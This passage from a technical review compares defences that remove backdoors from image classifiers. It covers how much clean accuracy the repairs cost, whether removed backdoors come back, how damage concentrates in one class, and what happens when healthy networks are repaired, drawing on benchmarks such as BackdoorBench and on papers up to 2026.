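The median for Neural Cleanse is misleading for a different reason. In 18 of the 40 networks, accuracy changed by no more than 0.01 points, which suggests that the method found nothing to repair. Where it removed a strong backdoor, it lowered accuracy by 3.22 points on average. Wu and colleagues also found its search for a trigger unstable. When they repeated tests with five random seeds, the method flagged the network in only some runs, and the ASR varied accordingly.

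Fine-Pruning's average accuracy loss comes almost entirely from two networks, both attacked with WaNet. Accuracy fell from 75.39% to 22.92% in one and from 79.32% to 25.72% in the other. Neither network needed repair, because the attacks had failed, with success rates of only 6.54% and 2.89% before Fine-Pruning. Across the other networks, Fine-Pruning raised accuracy by an average of 0.27 points. Accuracy collapsed again in the same two types of network at a poisoning ratio of 10%, but not at 1%.

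ANP lowered accuracy the most in a typical network. Its largest reduction was 9.9% of the network's starting accuracy, just under the 10% limit BackdoorBench sets for it. On PreAct-ResNet18 networks, ANP lowered accuracy by 5.57 points on average and left an ASR of 3.0%. The other four methods lowered accuracy by less than a point on those networks but left average ASRs of 59% to 79%.

### Differences between networks

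The accuracy cost depends on the network, as the results for plain fine-tuning show. Each row below averages results over the same eight attacks at a 5% poisoning ratio.

| Network | Accuracy before | Cost of fine-tuning | ASR before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 92.89% | 0.05 | 94% → 75% |
| VGG-19 | 89.80% | 0.43 | 72% → 49% |
| DenseNet-161 | 85.25% | 0.02 | 68% → 39% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 81.89% | 2.71 | 78% → 12% |
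| EfficientNet-B3 | 64.25% | 3.44 | 44% → 17% |

The two networks that lost the most accuracy also ended with the lowest ASRs. Identical settings probably changed their weights more, relative to what each network could tolerate, than those of the other three. But losing accuracy did not always improve protection. Fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of the EfficientNet-B3 with a BadNets trigger by 6.12 points, even though the attack's ASR was only 5.89% before fine-tuning.

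The average of 0.05 points for PreAct-ResNet18 also combines two opposite effects. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by an average of 0.62 points for the six attacks that only poison the data. It raised accuracy by about 1.7 points for WaNet and the input-aware attack, whose networks had started with accuracy one to two points below the others.

Vision transformers lost much more accuracy than the other networks. Wu and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained ViT-B/16 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, then repaired it with the same settings as the other networks. Across six attacks, plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy by an average of 43 percentage points, and five of the six networks fell from 87–96% to 33–45%. Neural Cleanse left one network unchanged and reduced the other five to 36–46%.

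Wu and colleagues conclude that defences developed for convolutional networks may not suit transformers. Their settings are at least as likely a cause of the lost accuracy, and the learning rate may have been too high for a pre-trained transformer. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on clean images, it lost only 3.58 points. Wu and colleagues' transformers ended with low attack success rates in most cases, but so would almost any badly damaged classifier.

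### Poisoning ratio and pruning threshold

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by a mean of 1.33 points at a poisoning ratio of 5% and 0.14 points at 10%, while NAD went from a loss of 0.93 points to a gain of 0.24. Most of this difference comes from the clean-label attack and SIG, because at 10% they reduce the network's clean accuracy and retraining restores it. Without these two attacks, the mean loss from fine-tuning is 1.02 points at 5% and 1.14 points at 10%, so the ratio itself makes almost no difference to that loss.

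The poisoning ratio also barely affected how much accuracy models lost under ANP. On PreAct-ResNet18, the average loss was 5.40 points at a ratio of 10%, 5.57 at 5% and 5.03 at 1%. The remaining ASR rose as the ratio fell, from 1.4% to 3.0% and then 11.0%. ANP seems to prune about as much of the network whether the backdoor is easy or hard to find.

The method prunes each neuron whose mask value falls below a threshold. Wu and colleagues varied this threshold on a PreAct-ResNet18 attacked by BadNets with a 3 by 3 patch.

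| Threshold | Cost, CIFAR-10 | ASR after | Cost, GTSRB | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.39 | 8.09% | −0.03 | 16.49% |
| 0.3 | 3.86 | 2.87% | 0.90 | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 5.95 | 1.20% | 0.88 | 0.00% |
| 0.5 | 11.15 | 0.43% | 2.63 | 0.00% |
| 0.6 | 21.05 | 0.07% | 4.21 | 0.00% |

On CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 lowered the ASR by less than three points and accuracy by another 17 points. Most of that accuracy loss was unnecessary, since an ASR of 2.87% is already low. On GTSRB, the same thresholds reduced accuracy far less, perhaps because traffic signs are easier to tell apart and the network has more redundant neurons. A threshold chosen on one dataset can therefore remove far too much, or too little, on another.

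A smaller comparison, in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, ran seven methods on CIFAR-10 against six attacks, with 14 networks per attack. The average accuracy losses were 0.5 points for Fine-Pruning, 0.8 for plain fine-tuning, 0.9 for NAD, 1.2 for Pang and colleagues' own distillation method, 1.6 for I-BAU, 2.6 for ANP and 5.1 for the path between two networks. Pang and colleagues' method lost slightly more accuracy than NAD but left an ASR of 3.7%, compared with NAD's 11%. Fine-Pruning, fine-tuning and NAD again lost less accuracy than ANP. ANP's average loss with 18-layer networks on this dataset has now been 1.5, 2.6 and 5.6 points in three sets of tests.

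### Default settings on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading conferences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, the full ImageNet with 1,000 classes. The papers reported clean accuracy for about 48% of the defences at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences.

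They then tested 16 defences themselves on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using five attacks, four types of network, and poisoning ratios from 0.5% to 20%. They ran more than 3,000 experiments, which took over 170 days of computing time. Every defence used the default settings in its published code.

The tests also included networks with no backdoor, which show how much damage a method does by itself. The table gives CIFAR-100 results for NAD and I-BAU, averaged over the attacks and networks.

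| Poisoning ratio | Accuracy after NAD | ASR after NAD | Accuracy after I-BAU | ASR after I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 68.3% | 0.6% | 39.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 65.1% | 32.0% | 39.4% | 24.6% |
| 1% | 64.5% | 33.2% | 40.2% | 24.6% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 20.5% | 38.6% | 25.9% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 25.0% | 38.2% | 26.2% |

I-BAU left networks at about 39% accuracy whether or not they had a backdoor, so its low accuracy has little to do with removing one. NAD left healthy networks 29 points more accurate than I-BAU did. NAD's accuracy was three to six points lower on poisoned networks than on healthy ones, but part of that gap may have existed before the repair, because poisoning can lower a network's starting accuracy. The averages leave out failed runs, so those for the two methods may not cover exactly the same networks.

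AIBD, a third method that works on trained networks, left networks without a backdoor at 3.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, where random guessing would give 1%.

On ImageNet-1K, NAD and I-BAU reduced accuracy to near zero on every type of network. Other methods either kept accuracy but left a high ASR, or did not finish within the 10-hour time limit. Only Metasift worked, with accuracy of roughly 66% to 80% and an ASR of at most 1%. But Metasift is applied before training and needs the poisoned training data, so it can't help a defender who only has a trained network. It also did poorly on the smaller CIFAR-100 dataset, where its average accuracy was 9% to 13%.

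By contrast, Logit-Margin Repulsion lost only 0.24 points on ImageNet in the tests by Yang and colleagues, but that test probably used only 12 of the 1,000 classes, and the method's inventors chose the settings. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that using default settings probably made several defences look worse than they could be. NAD is a likely example, because its default weight on imitation may be far too high for ImageNet networks. The near-zero accuracies show that the defaults do not transfer to ImageNet, and better settings might remove a backdoor without ruining the classifier.

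Abad and colleagues also propose a score for how consistently a defence works across datasets. The score is the average distance of the ASRs on each dataset from their mean, so lower is better. If a defence leaves ASRs of 0%, 10% and 20%, the mean is 10% and the score is (10 + 0 + 10) / 3, or about 6.7 points. I-BAU has one of the best scores, partly because it leaves the ImageNet-1K network with near-zero accuracy, as Abad and colleagues point out, and such a network rarely outputs the attacker's class. As with DER, a repair can score well even if it makes the classifier useless.

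One benchmark repeated its experiment for one attack on CIFAR-100 ten times with each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied considerably for more than half of them. A single run is therefore better evidence of how much a method reduces accuracy than of how well it removes the backdoor.

### Repairing a network with a small added matrix

NAD and I-BAU also did badly in *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026), which reports average accuracies of 64.5% after NAD and 54.6% after I-BAU, against 78.2% for its own method, LoRAcle.

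LoRAcle is based on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way to fine-tune large models. Instead of changing a layer's weight matrix W, the defender freezes it and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + (1/r) · BA

If W is a 512 × 512 matrix, it contains 262,144 weights. With r = 8, B is 512 × 8 and A is 8 × 512, so together they contain only 8,192 numbers. This limits how the repair can change the layer, which should help protect accuracy.

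The method has four steps:

1. Generate synthetic images for each class from the network itself, and train a small adapter (a pair A and B) on them. Look for a class whose adapter needs an unusually small change that is also unusually well aligned with the existing weights, and take it as the attacker's target.
2. Search for a small pattern that sends clean images to that class, as Neural Cleanse does.
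3. Add the pattern to 2,000 clean images, keep their true labels, and train only the adapter on them.
4. Of the versions saved during training, keep the one with the lowest ASR whose accuracy is within 5 points of the original.

If the pattern found in step 2 is large and diffuse, the method fine-tunes on clean images instead. Step 1 picked the right class in 86.7% of the networks tested.

The comparison used MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CIFAR-100, with a poisoning ratio of 20% and a 5% clean set. The attacks were BadNets, Blended and WaNet.

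| Method | Accuracy after | Mean ASR after | Median ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 54.6% | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| NAD | 64.5% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Fine-Pruning | 72.6% | 32.6% | 12.8% |
| ANP | 76.9% | 32.2% | 9.3% |
| LoRAcle | 78.2% | 19.9% | 9.7% |

The results for LoRAcle cover only networks in which it had identified the right class. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.9 points across its individual results, but this gain came from the vision transformers, whose accuracy rose by up to 9.1 points on GTSRB. On the three types of convolutional network, accuracy fell by an average of 0.1 points. This loss is very small, but a mean attack success rate of 19.9% means that some backdoors survived.

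### Why NAD and I-BAU lost so much accuracy

The averages are low partly because the networks were not very accurate to begin with. They include CIFAR-100, where accuracy after LoRAcle was only about 54%. Judging from LoRAcle's results, average accuracy before any repair was about 78%. From that baseline, NAD lost about 14 points and I-BAU about 24.

The true losses were probably larger, because Arazzi and Nocera could run NAD and I-BAU only on ResNet-18 and VGG-19, while the average of 78% also includes vision transformers, some of which were very inaccurate. In a separate clean-label test on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 started at 76.3%, VGG-19 at 87.4%, and the transformer at 52.0%.

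Arazzi and Nocera also applied NAD and I-BAU to CIFAR-10 networks that had no backdoor. Accuracy still fell by an average of 20 to 31 points, and one network dropped below 10%, so removing the backdoors does not explain the losses. Earlier tests had found smaller losses. Xu and colleagues measured a loss of 5.70 points for I-BAU on networks in which the attack had failed to implant a backdoor, and in BackdoorBench NAD lowered the accuracy of PreAct-ResNet18 by only 0.24 points. The losses in Arazzi and Nocera's 2026 tests must therefore come mainly from how they ran the two methods or from the networks they used. Their ResNet-18 started with an unusually low accuracy of 76.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 93% for the PreAct-ResNet18 networks in BackdoorBench.

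The settings are the most likely cause, but Arazzi and Nocera do not list the learning rates or the weight on imitation that they used for the two methods. They also limited the accuracy loss to 5 points for LoRAcle, Fine-Pruning and ANP, but cannot have done so for NAD and I-BAU, whose average losses are far above that. With the same limit, NAD and I-BAU would have kept more accuracy and probably left more of the backdoor. The comparison therefore can't show that LoRAcle has a better trade-off than a well-tuned NAD.

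The two recent studies do not independently confirm that I-BAU reduces accuracy so much. Arazzi and Nocera also co-wrote *SoK*, and the two sets of tests may share code or settings. Other groups reported average losses for I-BAU on CIFAR-10 ranging from 1.6 to 5.4 points.

LoRAcle falsely detected a backdoor in a quarter of 48 networks that had none, and the unnecessary repairs lowered their accuracy by 2.7 points on average and 4.7 at most. The 5-point limit guarantees that the maximum loss is about that size. A defender who doesn't know the target class might train the network to resist patterns for all ten classes. In a test with BadNets, this lowered accuracy by 17.4 points, compared with 0.1 points when the target was known.

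The method also lost more accuracy against Narcissus, a clean-label attack that spreads a faint pattern over the whole image. When given the target class, the method lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.9 to 4.9 points in the convolutional networks and by 14 points in the vision transformer. The other methods lost 18 to 76 points when they pushed the ASR towards zero. Arazzi and Nocera attribute this to the diffuse trigger sharing features with ordinary images, features that repairing the whole network has to overwrite.

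### Results side by side

The table below lists average results from this section and earlier ones. Accuracy costs are in percentage points, and a negative cost means accuracy rose. The size of the clean set is given as a share of the training data. The ULRL figure excludes the Blind attack, and the costs of about 14 and 24 points are estimates based on the starting accuracy of 78%.

| Method | Dataset | Network | Clean set | Cost | ASR after | Tests by | Year |
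|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 5% | 0.05 | 75% | Wu and colleagues | 2022 |
| Fine-Pruning | CIFAR-10 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 5% | 0.04 | 72% | Wu and colleagues | 2022 |
| Neural Cleanse | CIFAR-10 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 5% | 0.85 | 59% | Wu and colleagues | 2022 |
| ANP | CIFAR-10 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 5% | 5.57 | 3% | Wu and colleagues | 2022 |
| ANP | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1% | 1.47 | below 4% | Wu and Wang | 2021 |
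| Channel Lipschitz pruning | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | none | 0.67 | 3% | Zheng and colleagues | 2022 |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | none | 18.00 | 29% | Iwahana and colleagues | 2025 |
| NAD | CIFAR-10, GTSRB | WRN-16-1 | 5% | 2.66 | 7% | Li, Lyu and colleagues | 2021 |
| NAD | CIFAR-10 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 5% | 0.24 | 79% | Wu and colleagues | 2022 |
| NAD | Four datasets | ResNet-18, VGG-19 | 5% | about 14 | 13% | Arazzi and Nocera | 2026 |
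| ARGD | CIFAR-10 | WRN-16-1 | 5% | 1.28 | 2% | Xia and colleagues | 2022 |
| Distillation without labels | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 5% | 1.15 | 4% | Pang and colleagues | 2022 |
| Feature shift tuning | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 2% | 0.99 | 1% | Min, Qin and colleagues | 2023 |
| ULRL | Tiny ImageNet | PreAct-ResNet18 | 1% | 1.68 | below 3% | Min, Pham and Sun | 2024 |
| Latent-change reconstruction | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 5% | 1.49 | 2% | Iwahana and colleagues | 2025 |
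| Latent-change reconstruction | Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 5% | 3.28 | below 1% | Iwahana and colleagues | 2025 |
| I-BAU | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1% | 5.39 | 16% | Yang and colleagues | 2026 |
| I-BAU | Four datasets | ResNet-18, VGG-19 | 5% | about 24 | 8% | Arazzi and Nocera | 2026 |
| Logit-Margin Repulsion | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1% | 0.52 | 1% | Yang and colleagues | 2026 |
| LoRAcle | Four datasets | Four types | 5% | −0.9 | 20% | Arazzi and Nocera | 2026 |

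## Checks on what average accuracy leaves out

A small loss of accuracy means little if the backdoor is still in the network. The backdoor may remain even when the attack success rate (ASR) is low, because a low ASR only shows that the original trigger no longer works on the network in its present state. Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a repair has damaged one class far more than the others, or damaged a network that had no backdoor to begin with.

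### Backdoors that return after a repair

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether repairs had removed the backdoor or only suppressed it. The repairs they tested included their own method, feature shift tuning. They backdoored networks with four attacks, repaired them, and then briefly trained each repaired network on clean images mixed with a few triggered ones. After the same training, a network that had never had a backdoor had an average ASR of only 2.7%, so a much higher ASR in a repaired network means that part of the old backdoor had survived.

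The table gives averages for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning ratio of 5%. The networks started with an accuracy of 94.57% and an ASR of 99%. The costs are differences between the reported accuracies.

| Repair | Accuracy cost | ASR after repair | ASR after brief further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature shift tuning | 0.59 | 0.7% | 94% |
| ANP | 0.84 | 1.5% | 84% |
| I-BAU | 1.49 | 2.9% | 98% |
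| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 1.50 | 3.0% | 87% |
| Trigger reconstruction | 1.94 | 1.5% | 92% |
| Path-aware minimisation | 1.89 | 2.2% | 5% |
| Fine-tuning with the true trigger | 1.05 | 1.3% | 2% |

The top five rows show existing methods. All five had succeeded by the usual measures, yet the backdoor came back at almost full strength. It returned less completely with a ResNet-50, to between 57% and 90%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where the researchers reran three of the five methods, it returned to between 59% and 91%.

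This happens only if someone retrains the network on triggered images, so it is a risk mainly for users who adapt a repaired network with outside data. But Min and colleagues also found that an attacker could exploit the surviving backdoor without changing the network.

The bottom row is a benchmark that no real defender can match, because the researchers fine-tuned the network on correctly labeled images that contained the actual trigger. The backdoor did not return, and accuracy fell by about one point. Lasting removal was therefore possible in these networks with a smaller loss of accuracy than three of the five existing methods caused.

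### What lasting removal cost

To find out why this benchmark held up, the researchers blended the weights of each repaired network with those of its backdoored original. After fine-tuning with the true trigger, the blend resisted the trigger until more than 80% of it came from the backdoored network. With the other repairs, ASR was already above 20% when the backdoored network's share was not far above half, because those repairs had left the weights too close to the backdoored network's.

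Path-aware minimisation, the group's remedy, pushes the weights further away. It first reconstructs an approximate trigger, as one of the existing methods does. It then trains on clean images and on images with that trigger, all correctly labelled, and minimises

average of L( f(x; W + ρ · (W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖), y )

where W are the current weights, W₀ the backdoored ones and L the loss. The loss comes from a network that lies a distance ρ back towards the backdoored one. If W is (3, 4) and W₀ is (0, 0), then ρ = 0.5 gives the weights (2.7, 3.6). The backdoor is stronger there, so training continues to find something to correct after the repaired network itself already looks clean.

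The remedy lowered accuracy by 1.89 points on CIFAR-10, 3.27 on CIFAR-100 and 4.87 on Tiny ImageNet. Min and colleagues describe the drop as around 2% on all three, which understates it for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Fine-tuning with the true trigger lowered accuracy by 1.05, 2.05 and 2.35 points, so roughly half of the remedy's loss on Tiny ImageNet was avoidable in principle.

The loss also depends on ρ. These are the results for the Blended attack on CIFAR-10:

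| ρ | Accuracy cost | ASR after repair | ASR after brief further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 6.33% | 33.29% |
| 0.3 | 1.13 | 2.07% | 10.06% |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.67% | 2.69% |
| 0.7 | 2.65 | 0.50% | 2.62% |
| 0.9 | 2.78 | 1.00% | 0.30% |

Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers accuracy by 0.7 points and prevents most of the backdoor's return. Raising it further lowers accuracy by another 1.35 points with almost no added benefit, since even a network that never had a backdoor reached an ASR of 8.12% in this test. A defender can't tell at what value of ρ the benefit levels off. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used 0.5 against two of the attacks and 0.9 against the other two, and a defender would not know which attack to expect. They suggest choosing ρ so that accuracy stays above a threshold such as 92%, so the accuracy loss is again partly a matter of choice.

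### Are cheap repairs shallow?

A repair that barely lowers accuracy has not necessarily left the backdoor mostly intact. Within a single method, smaller accuracy losses do tend to go with weaker removal, as the table for ρ shows. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) likewise reports a linear trade-off for fine-tuning, in which the backdoor weakens as the defender accepts a larger loss of accuracy. It also notes an exception for methods such as Neural Cleanse, which do not lower accuracy much.

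Results across methods do not consistently support the inference that repairs that lose little accuracy are shallow. If the inference held, methods that lose less accuracy should have a higher ASR after further training, so the correlation between accuracy loss and ASR should be negative. For the five existing methods, the correlation is about 0.2 on the ResNet-18 and about −0.7 on the ResNet-50, but five methods are too few for either figure to mean much.

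In individual comparisons, the accuracy a method lost did not indicate how thoroughly it removed the backdoor. Trigger reconstruction and path-aware minimisation lost almost the same accuracy on the ResNet-18, but the backdoor returned to 92% after trigger reconstruction and to 5% after path-aware minimisation. Feature shift tuning lost the least accuracy of any method on CIFAR-10 and the most on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where it lost 5.84 and 7.18 points and the backdoor still returned to 85% and 77%.

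A different measure gives a partly different ranking. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked inside repaired networks instead of retraining them. They picked out the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor and compared the neurons' responses to triggered images in three networks: the backdoored one, the repaired one and a clean one. Their backdoor existence coefficient is

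average over layers of (S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

where S is how similar a network's responses are to those of the backdoored network, with 1 for identical responses. If the clean network scores 0.4 in some layer and the repaired one 0.7, that layer's coefficient is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. A clean network has a coefficient of 0 and an untouched backdoored one a coefficient of 1.

The coefficients stayed well above zero even where ASR had dropped to almost zero. They were relatively low for I-BAU, sharpness-aware fine-tuning and the unlearning method SAU, and high for feature shift tuning. Zhu and colleagues suggest that feature shift tuning mainly interrupts the backdoor by resetting a layer, whereas the other three methods resemble training against hostile inputs.

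Together with the CIFAR-10 accuracy losses above, this seems to support the inference, since feature shift tuning lost the least accuracy and kept the most residue. But only three methods appear in both comparisons, and I-BAU, despite its low coefficient, had the most complete return of the backdoor after further training. How closely a network's activity resembles the old backdoor is evidently different from how easily the network can relearn it. The coefficients also appear only as points on a plot, so they can't be compared precisely with accuracy.

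Both studies date from 2024, so they do not cover Logit-Margin Repulsion or LoRAcle. These methods lose little accuracy, but it is unclear whether the removal lasts. Arazzi and Nocera found a warning sign in 2026 when they tested LoRAcle against a backdoor designed to evade it. During the repair, ASR swung between 0% and 100% from one pass over the data to another without settling. They could find a version of the network in which the backdoor was inactive, but they do not describe this as a stable removal.

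### Losses concentrated in one class

CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each of its ten classes. Suppose a repair lowers accuracy on trucks from 93% to 83% and changes nothing else. The network gets 100 more images wrong out of 10,000, so average accuracy falls by one point. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the same ten-point loss in one class would lower the average by 0.05 points. A network with 58% accuracy in every class could fall to 0% on one of them, and its average would drop by only 0.29 points.

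The attacker's target class is most at risk of losing accuracy, because many repairs work by making the network less likely to choose it. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) measures this risk most clearly. Its method first identifies the target class and reconstructs a trigger, then builds a second version of the network, adjusted so that triggered images produce the same internal activity as clean ones. Only images that the original network puts into the target class go through the second version; the rest keep their labels. If the two versions disagree on an image, the method flags it as triggered and uses the second version's label.

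In tests of six triggers on CIFAR-10, with trucks as the target class, average accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 1.3 points, but accuracy on trucks fell by 11 to 20 points. The method re-examines only images that the original network labelled as trucks, and it wrongly flagged 11% to 20% of clean truck images. The network had classified these images correctly, but each ended up with a wrong label. With the Blended and SIG attacks, average accuracy fell further, by 3.2 and 5.5 points, but the researchers do not report how many clean truck images the method flagged in those two cases.

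With the BadNets trigger, the errors on trucks, the target class, would alone have lowered average accuracy by 1.39 points. The average fell by only 0.90, so it understated the damage to that class. Accuracy on the other nine classes must have risen, probably because the second version also corrected some images that the original network had mistaken for trucks.

Other class-by-class results are more reassuring, but they come from defenders who had the poisoned training data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) retrained a handwritten-digit network after a third of its training data had been poisoned, and reports error rates of at most 1.6% for every class. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) finds only minor drops in accuracy in some CIFAR-10 and GTSRB classes, compared with the same classes in a normally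 trained network. That defence trains a side branch to absorb the backdoor. The branch has too little capacity to learn rare traffic signs, which might otherwise be especially vulnerable, so the main network learns them.

A brief search found no class-by-class accuracies for networks repaired by ordinary pruning, fine-tuning or distillation. Without them, an average drop of 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 could mean a loss of 1.5 points in every class or of 15 points in the target class alone. The difference would matter to someone who relies on the classifier to recognise trucks. Logit-Margin Repulsion suppresses the target class before trying to restore it, and its average accuracy loss does not show how fully that class recovers.

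### Repairing a network that never had a backdoor

A defender who repairs every downloaded network will mostly repair networks that have no backdoor. Yet most of the papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed do not discuss how the defence affects such networks. More papers have done so over the years, though often vaguely.

*Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* reports early measurements from five repairs applied to a ResNet-18 trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 and to networks backdoored with BadNets.

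| Method | Cost without a backdoor | Cost with a BadNets backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 18.77 | 4.78 |
| I-BAU | 6.84 | 6.22 |
| ARGD | 3.43 | 4.33 |
| NAD | 0.64 | 3.08 |
| Path between two networks | 0.38 | 3.71 |

ANP lowered accuracy by 1.7 points more than NAD on backdoored networks and by 18 points more on the healthy network. If one network in a hundred has a backdoor and the defender repairs all hundred, the expected accuracy loss per network is about 0.7 points with NAD and 18.6 with ANP. The loss on backdoored networks, the figure most papers report, has almost no effect on either number.

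ANP's huge loss may not be typical. In *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023), a healthy network with 95.21% accuracy lost only 1.23 points to ANP, 1.65 to I-BAU and 2.93 to plain fine-tuning. The same three methods lowered a BadNets network's accuracy by between 5.1 and 7.0 points. These results are the reverse of another group's finding that ANP does far more harm to a healthy network than to a backdoored one.

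The 2026 tests widen the range of measured losses. Xu, Xu and Zhu measured a loss of 5.70 points for I-BAU, close to the 6.84 in the table. But Arazzi and Nocera found average losses of 20 to 31 points for NAD and I-BAU, far larger than those in the table and, for NAD, at least 30 times as large. As in the benchmarks, the most likely cause is different settings. A defender whose network was healthy could at least notice a 20-point loss by testing the altered network on held-out images, and then go back to the original.

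Checking for a backdoor first, and repairing only the networks that seem to have one, can avoid these losses. The 2023 activation-correction method does this, and it left the healthy network unchanged. How much accuracy this preserves depends on how often the detector is wrong. LoRAcle raised false alarms for 10 of 24 healthy networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but for only 2 of 24 trained on GTSRB or CIFAR-100, where its two separate searches are less likely to settle on the same class by mistake. The false alarms lowered accuracy by an average of 2.7 points each, or about 0.7 points when averaged over all 48 healthy networks.

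Detection can also select the wrong classes for repair. On CIFAR-10 networks with a poisoning ratio of 20%, the classes that LoRAcle selected included the real target 96% of the time. At a ratio of 1%, it selected more classes, about three per network instead of two, but included the target only 42% of the time. According to Arazzi and Nocera, each class repaired by mistake lowers accuracy by roughly two points, and if the real target is not among the selected classes, the defender may lose that accuracy without removing the backdoor.
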